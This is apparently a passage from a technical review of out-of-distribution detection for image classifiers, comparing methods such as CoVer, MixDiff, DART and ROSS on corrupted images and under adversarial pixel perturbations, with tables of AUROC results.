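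Lee and colleagues prove that, for a simple linear classifier, there is always an auxiliary image that makes an overconfident OOD image look more uncertain than the reference. Their proof doesn't guarantee that a randomly chosen auxiliary image will do this. In practice, they use other images from the same batch, which may also be OOD.

MixDiff produced consistent but small gains with CLIP. Lee and colleagues report that it raised the mean AUROC over five tests on small photographs from 87.5% to 88.9% for the MSP, from 87.2% to 87.8% for energy and from 89.6% to 90.4% for MCM. Two extra passes were enough for some improvement. MixDiff also worked when the model returned only a class name, although its AUROC of 63% is too low to be of much use.

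The MixDiff score still separated in-distribution from out-of-distribution images within narrow bands of maximum softmax probability (MSP). This suggests that blending provides information that the MSP alone does not, although regression toward the mean could also explain the difference.

Lee and colleagues also tested MixDiff without the known images, using entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. The AUROC was 89.1% for the original image alone, 89.9% for the full method, and 89.0% for MixDiff without the known images. That last version combines the original's uncertainty with the average uncertainty of its blended copies, much as CoVer would. Comparing the test image with known images from random classes also gave 89.0%. With blending, the whole gain therefore came from comparing the image with known examples of its predicted class, which neither CoVer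 nor an ordinary consistency score does.

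## What happens when inputs arrive already corrupted or are chosen to deceive?

In most of the tests so far, the images arrived undamaged and only the detector corrupted them. But an outdoor camera also takes pictures through fog, and a dog in fog still belongs to a known class. Most researchers want a detector to accept such an image because, as *COOkeD* (2025) puts it, the classifier should be able to classify known objects even when lighting or image quality changes. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues instead that detectors should flag these images, because predictions on them may be unreliable. One threshold can't meet both aims for the same image. Flagging makes sense for a system that passes doubtful images to a person, but it is a different task from detecting unknown classes.

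Some detectors reject corrupted images whether or not the user wants them to. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a strong enough covariate shift is likely to make some methods treat an image as OOD.

### Thresholds set on clean images

Fog lowers the scores of ID images, so a threshold that accepts 95% of clean ones accepts fewer foggy ones. In the earlier bell-curve model, clean ID scores had a mean of 0.70 and a spread of 0.15, which put the threshold at 0.453. If fog lowers the mean to 0.60 and the spread stays the same, a detector that scores only the original image rejects 16% of ID images instead of 5%.

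CoVer corrupts the foggy photograph again. Suppose it makes one corrupted copy of each photograph, the copies of clean ID photographs score 0.10 lower on average than the originals, and the original and copy scores have a correlation of 0.6. The threshold for the average of the two scores is then 0.429. The number of foggy photographs that fall below it depends on how much more confidence they lose in the copy.

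| Further loss in the copy | Mean CoVer score in fog | Known objects rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.575 | 14% |
| 0.10 | 0.550 | 18% |
| 0.20 | 0.500 | 30% |

Averaging therefore does worse than the single score here unless the fog has already caused much of the damage that the second corruption would cause. Lower contrast could easily compound the damage because the reductions multiply. If fog halves the contrast and the detector then reduces what is left to a tenth, a twentieth of the original remains.

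No published study has measured how CoVer performs on inputs that are already corrupted or chosen to deceive. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (Sharma and Dutta, 2026) provides a close parallel, with tests of CLIP and two similar models. One of the rules tested keeps every class whose probability exceeds a threshold, set so that it keeps the true class for 90% of clean ImageNet photographs. The rule kept the true class for only 77% to 84% of sketches of the same classes, and for 29% to 45% of a set of photographs selected to be hard for classifiers.

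The losses were also uneven across classes. Another rule kept the true class for about 86% of the sketches overall, but for fewer than 70% in about a tenth of the classes. CLIP's accuracy on clean photographs of a class barely predicted whether that class would fall below 70%.

A user could reset the threshold with ID photographs taken in fog. This restores the 95% acceptance rate, but the detector also accepts more OOD images if fog has brought ID and OOD scores closer together.

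### When both ID and OOD images are corrupted

*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* corrupts both ID and OOD images and measures how much closer together they get. It uses five OOD collections for each set of ID images and averages the results over these collections and 15 corruptions at severity 5.

| Network and ID images | Score | AUROC, clean | AUROC, corrupted | FPR95, clean | FPR95, corrupted |
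|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegNetY, ImageNet | MSP | 86.9% | 72.8% | 44.6% | 71.6% |
| RegNetY, ImageNet | Energy | 85.5% | 76.2% | 38.3% | 68.9% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | MSP | 75.3% | 61.6% | 80.4% | 89.2% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | Energy | 76.8% | 64.3% | 80.0% | 87.9% |
| CLIP, ImageNet | MCM | 96.4% | 81.4% | 14.4% | 63.1% |

(MCM's clean FPR95 is far below the 43% in Zhang and colleagues' tests of the same CLIP network, so the set-ups must differ.)

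The FPR95 threshold for the corrupted tests comes from corrupted ID images, so resetting the threshold does not remove these losses. Scores that rely on statistics from clean training images did worst. With RegNetY, the AUROC of a version of the Mahalanobis distance fell from 81% to 26%, which means it usually ranked OOD images above ID ones. ODIN's AUROC hardly changed, going from 82% to 80%.

The study's own method, DART, updates two running averages of the network's features as images arrive, one for images it currently classifies as ID and one for those it classifies as OOD. It scores each new image by its relative distance from the two. DART's AUROC on corrupted ImageNet was 89%, the best of the 20 methods compared. But half of the images in each batch were OOD, usually from a single collection, which makes their average easier to track. When the researchers mixed all five collections,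 the AUROC dropped to 68%.

CoVer's results on images that arrive already corrupted are unknown. Zhang and colleagues in effect tested a single-pass detector on such images when they scored only the copies with contrast corruption at severity 5, though they did not describe it that way. CLIP's AUROC fell sharply, as a single-pass detector's would if every photograph arrived in that state. CoVer would have to start from those scores and corrupt the images further.

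A "full-spectrum" test uses an ID set that mixes clean and shifted images. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) used this test to compare several methods that modify activations, with ImageNet and a 200-class subset as ID, and ASH-S did best.

### What blurring a noisy image reveals

Corrupted copies are more useful when the input is already damaged by noise than by other corruptions, at least for finding wrong predictions on known classes. Kalita and Singh tested this with their 14 CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 test images with 19 types of corruption. Over all corruptions together, their consistency score had a slightly lower AUROC than the MSP, at 82.8% compared with 83.5%.

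The results behind this average varied widely by type of corruption. Under four kinds of noise, consistency beat the logit margin (the gap between the top two logits) by 5 to 11 percentage points. Under blur it was about 4 points worse, and under weather and digital corruptions it was about level or worse. Noise also made the networks the most overconfident, with average confidence 38 points above accuracy.

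Blur was the most useful single alteration for noisy images. A score based on the blurred copy alone had an AUROC of 87.8%, compared with 75.3% for the margin. The blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its eight neighbours. If the noise varies independently from pixel to pixel, this averaging reduces its standard deviation by about 36% with the weights in this study, while barely changing shapes several pixels wide.

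Suppose noise has raised the bird logit of a frog photograph from 2 to 5, above the frog logit of 4. If blurring removes 36% of the noise's contribution, the bird logit falls to 3.9 and the prediction changes to "frog". Blurring a bird photograph with the same logits would change them little, because they come from the bird's shape. The two images have the same logits before blurring but different logits after it, so the copies add information and the redundancy condition fails.

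Feature squeezing, an earlier defence against deliberate deception, uses the same idea. It smooths an image or reduces its number of colour levels, and flags the image if the prediction changes.

Averaging would also separate these two images. With only these two classes, the MSP of both photographs is 0.73 before blurring, but the frog's falls to 0.52 afterwards, for an average of 0.63. Kalita and Singh report no results for average confidence on corrupted images, so the case for averaging here is based only on this example.

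They also trained a simple model to combine the consistency measures with ordinary confidence. On noisy images, how much the consistency measures helped depended on the labelled images used to train this model.

| Training images | Gain in AUROC on noisy images |
|---|---|
| The same type of noise | 13 points |
| Other corruptions, including other types of noise | 6.7 points |
| Clean images only | 0.9 points |
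| Other corruptions, no noise | 0.2 points |

The plain consistency score needs no such training and still beat the margin under noise. But it did worse on clean and blurred images, so a user would have to know that the images were noisy before choosing it.

### Small changes chosen to deceive

An attacker can deliberately raise a classifier's confidence in a wrong class, as noise does by accident. The attacker uses the network's gradients to find a pattern of tiny pixel changes that raises the score of a chosen class. The attack budget is the most that any pixel may change. A budget of 2/255 is two brightness steps out of 255, which people can hardly notice.

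In *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) attacked OOD detectors in two ways. They raised the confidence of OOD images, so that a detector might accept a mailbox as a stop sign, and lowered the confidence of ID images, so that it might reject a real stop sign. With a perturbation budget of only 1/255, AUROC on a CIFAR-10 network fell from 92% to 10% for MSP, from 94% to 28% for ODIN, and from 89% to 33% for the Mahalanobis distance.

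Training on attacked ID images raised the MSP's AUROC under attack to 67%, and adding attacked outliers to the training data raised it to 91%. *HALO* (2025) also concludes, from a small two-dimensional example, that making the classifier robust is not enough to make detection robust.

Kalita and Singh studied a different attack, which makes the classifier mislabel a known object. The object is still ID, so an OOD detector is correct to accept the image, but a user would want a warning. They predicted that consistency would separate clean images from attacked ones better than the MSP and the margin would, then measured how well each score did.

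| Score (AUROC) | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 37% | 11% | 2% |
| Consistency, all six alterations | 83% | 80% | 73% |
| Consistency, noise only | 58% | 22% | 6% |
| Change in features | 91% | 94% | 89% |

The MSP did worse than guessing because the attack made the networks more confident than they were on clean images. The consistency score did much better, and measuring how much the network's last features changed under the same six alterations worked better still. Noise alone, the best alteration for detecting house numbers, was nearly useless here, probably because slight random noise leaves most of the attacker's pattern in place, whereas smoothing removes part of it.

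This attacker did not know about the detector. Kalita and Singh then tested an attacker who knew about it and searched for changes that altered the prediction and kept the new prediction stable across the six alterations. The table gives results for four networks at a budget of 4/255.

| Weight on stability | Attacks that changed the prediction | Detection AUROC, consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 81% |
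| 1 | 70% | 67% |
| 5 | 6% | 9% |

With the highest weight, attacked images were more stable than clean ones and detection collapsed, but hardly any attacks still fooled the classifier. The middle setting is more worrying because 70% of attacks succeeded and detection was weak. With a budget of 8/255, attacks at that setting succeeded 86% of the time and the detection AUROC was the same. Kalita and Singh tried only this one way of combining the two aims, and they do not claim that their detector is robust.

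### What this implies for averaged scores

Zhang and colleagues compare the idea behind CoVer to defences that apply random transformations, but they report no test of CoVer against attacks, and there appears to be no later one. The closest work is *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026). Its detector, ROSS, adds random noise to 25 copies of an image and takes the median of their scores. If the median is above a threshold that 95% of ID images pass, ROSS adds a bonus that is larger when the scores vary less.

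In attacks on CIFAR-10 networks with a perturbation budget of 4/255, the MSP's AUROC was 49% when the attacker lowered the scores of ID images and 25% when the attacker raised the scores of OOD images. ROSS with the MSP reached 70% in both cases. PRO keeps the lowest score found near an image. With GEN as its base score, it reached 72% against the first attack but only 41% against the second.

The protection has a cost on ordinary images. These results are for ROSS with GEN, at different noise strengths.

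| Noise strength | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, OOD scores raised (8/255) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91% | 19% |
| 0.05 | 90% | 44% |
| 0.1 | 85% | 54% |
| 0.25 | 59% | 50% |

Even the best result under this attack is close to guessing. The main attacks targeted the underlying score instead of ROSS itself. Stoica and colleagues also attacked ROSS directly, but this worked slightly less well. A well-designed attack on the whole detector, however, should do at least as well as an attack on one part of it, so their direct attack may have been too weak.

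These results cannot be applied directly to CoVer, because ROSS uses noise, a median and a stability bonus. But together with Kalita and Singh's tests, they suggest that CoVer's protection would depend on whether the attack still affects the copies' scores. Suppose an OOD image scores 0.40, each of its copies scores 0.30, and an attack raises the original's score to 0.99. If the copies stay at 0.30, the average of the original and one copy is 0.65, so a threshold of 0.50 would accept the image. With twelve copies, the average is 0.35, so the same threshold would reject it.

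The attack would probably survive in many of CoVer's corrupted copies. With ASH, CLIPN and NegLabel, CoVer changes only brightness and saturation, which does not smooth the image. With MCM, its corruptions include three kinds of blur, which are more likely to weaken the attack.

An attacker who knows the list of corruptions could search for an image whose corrupted copies also get high confidence, which would raise the average. This may be easier than fooling a consistency score, because the copies can get high confidence for different classes. Averaging each class's probability across the copies before taking the highest would require the copies to agree on a class for the score to be high, but nobody has tested whether this would make an attack much harder.
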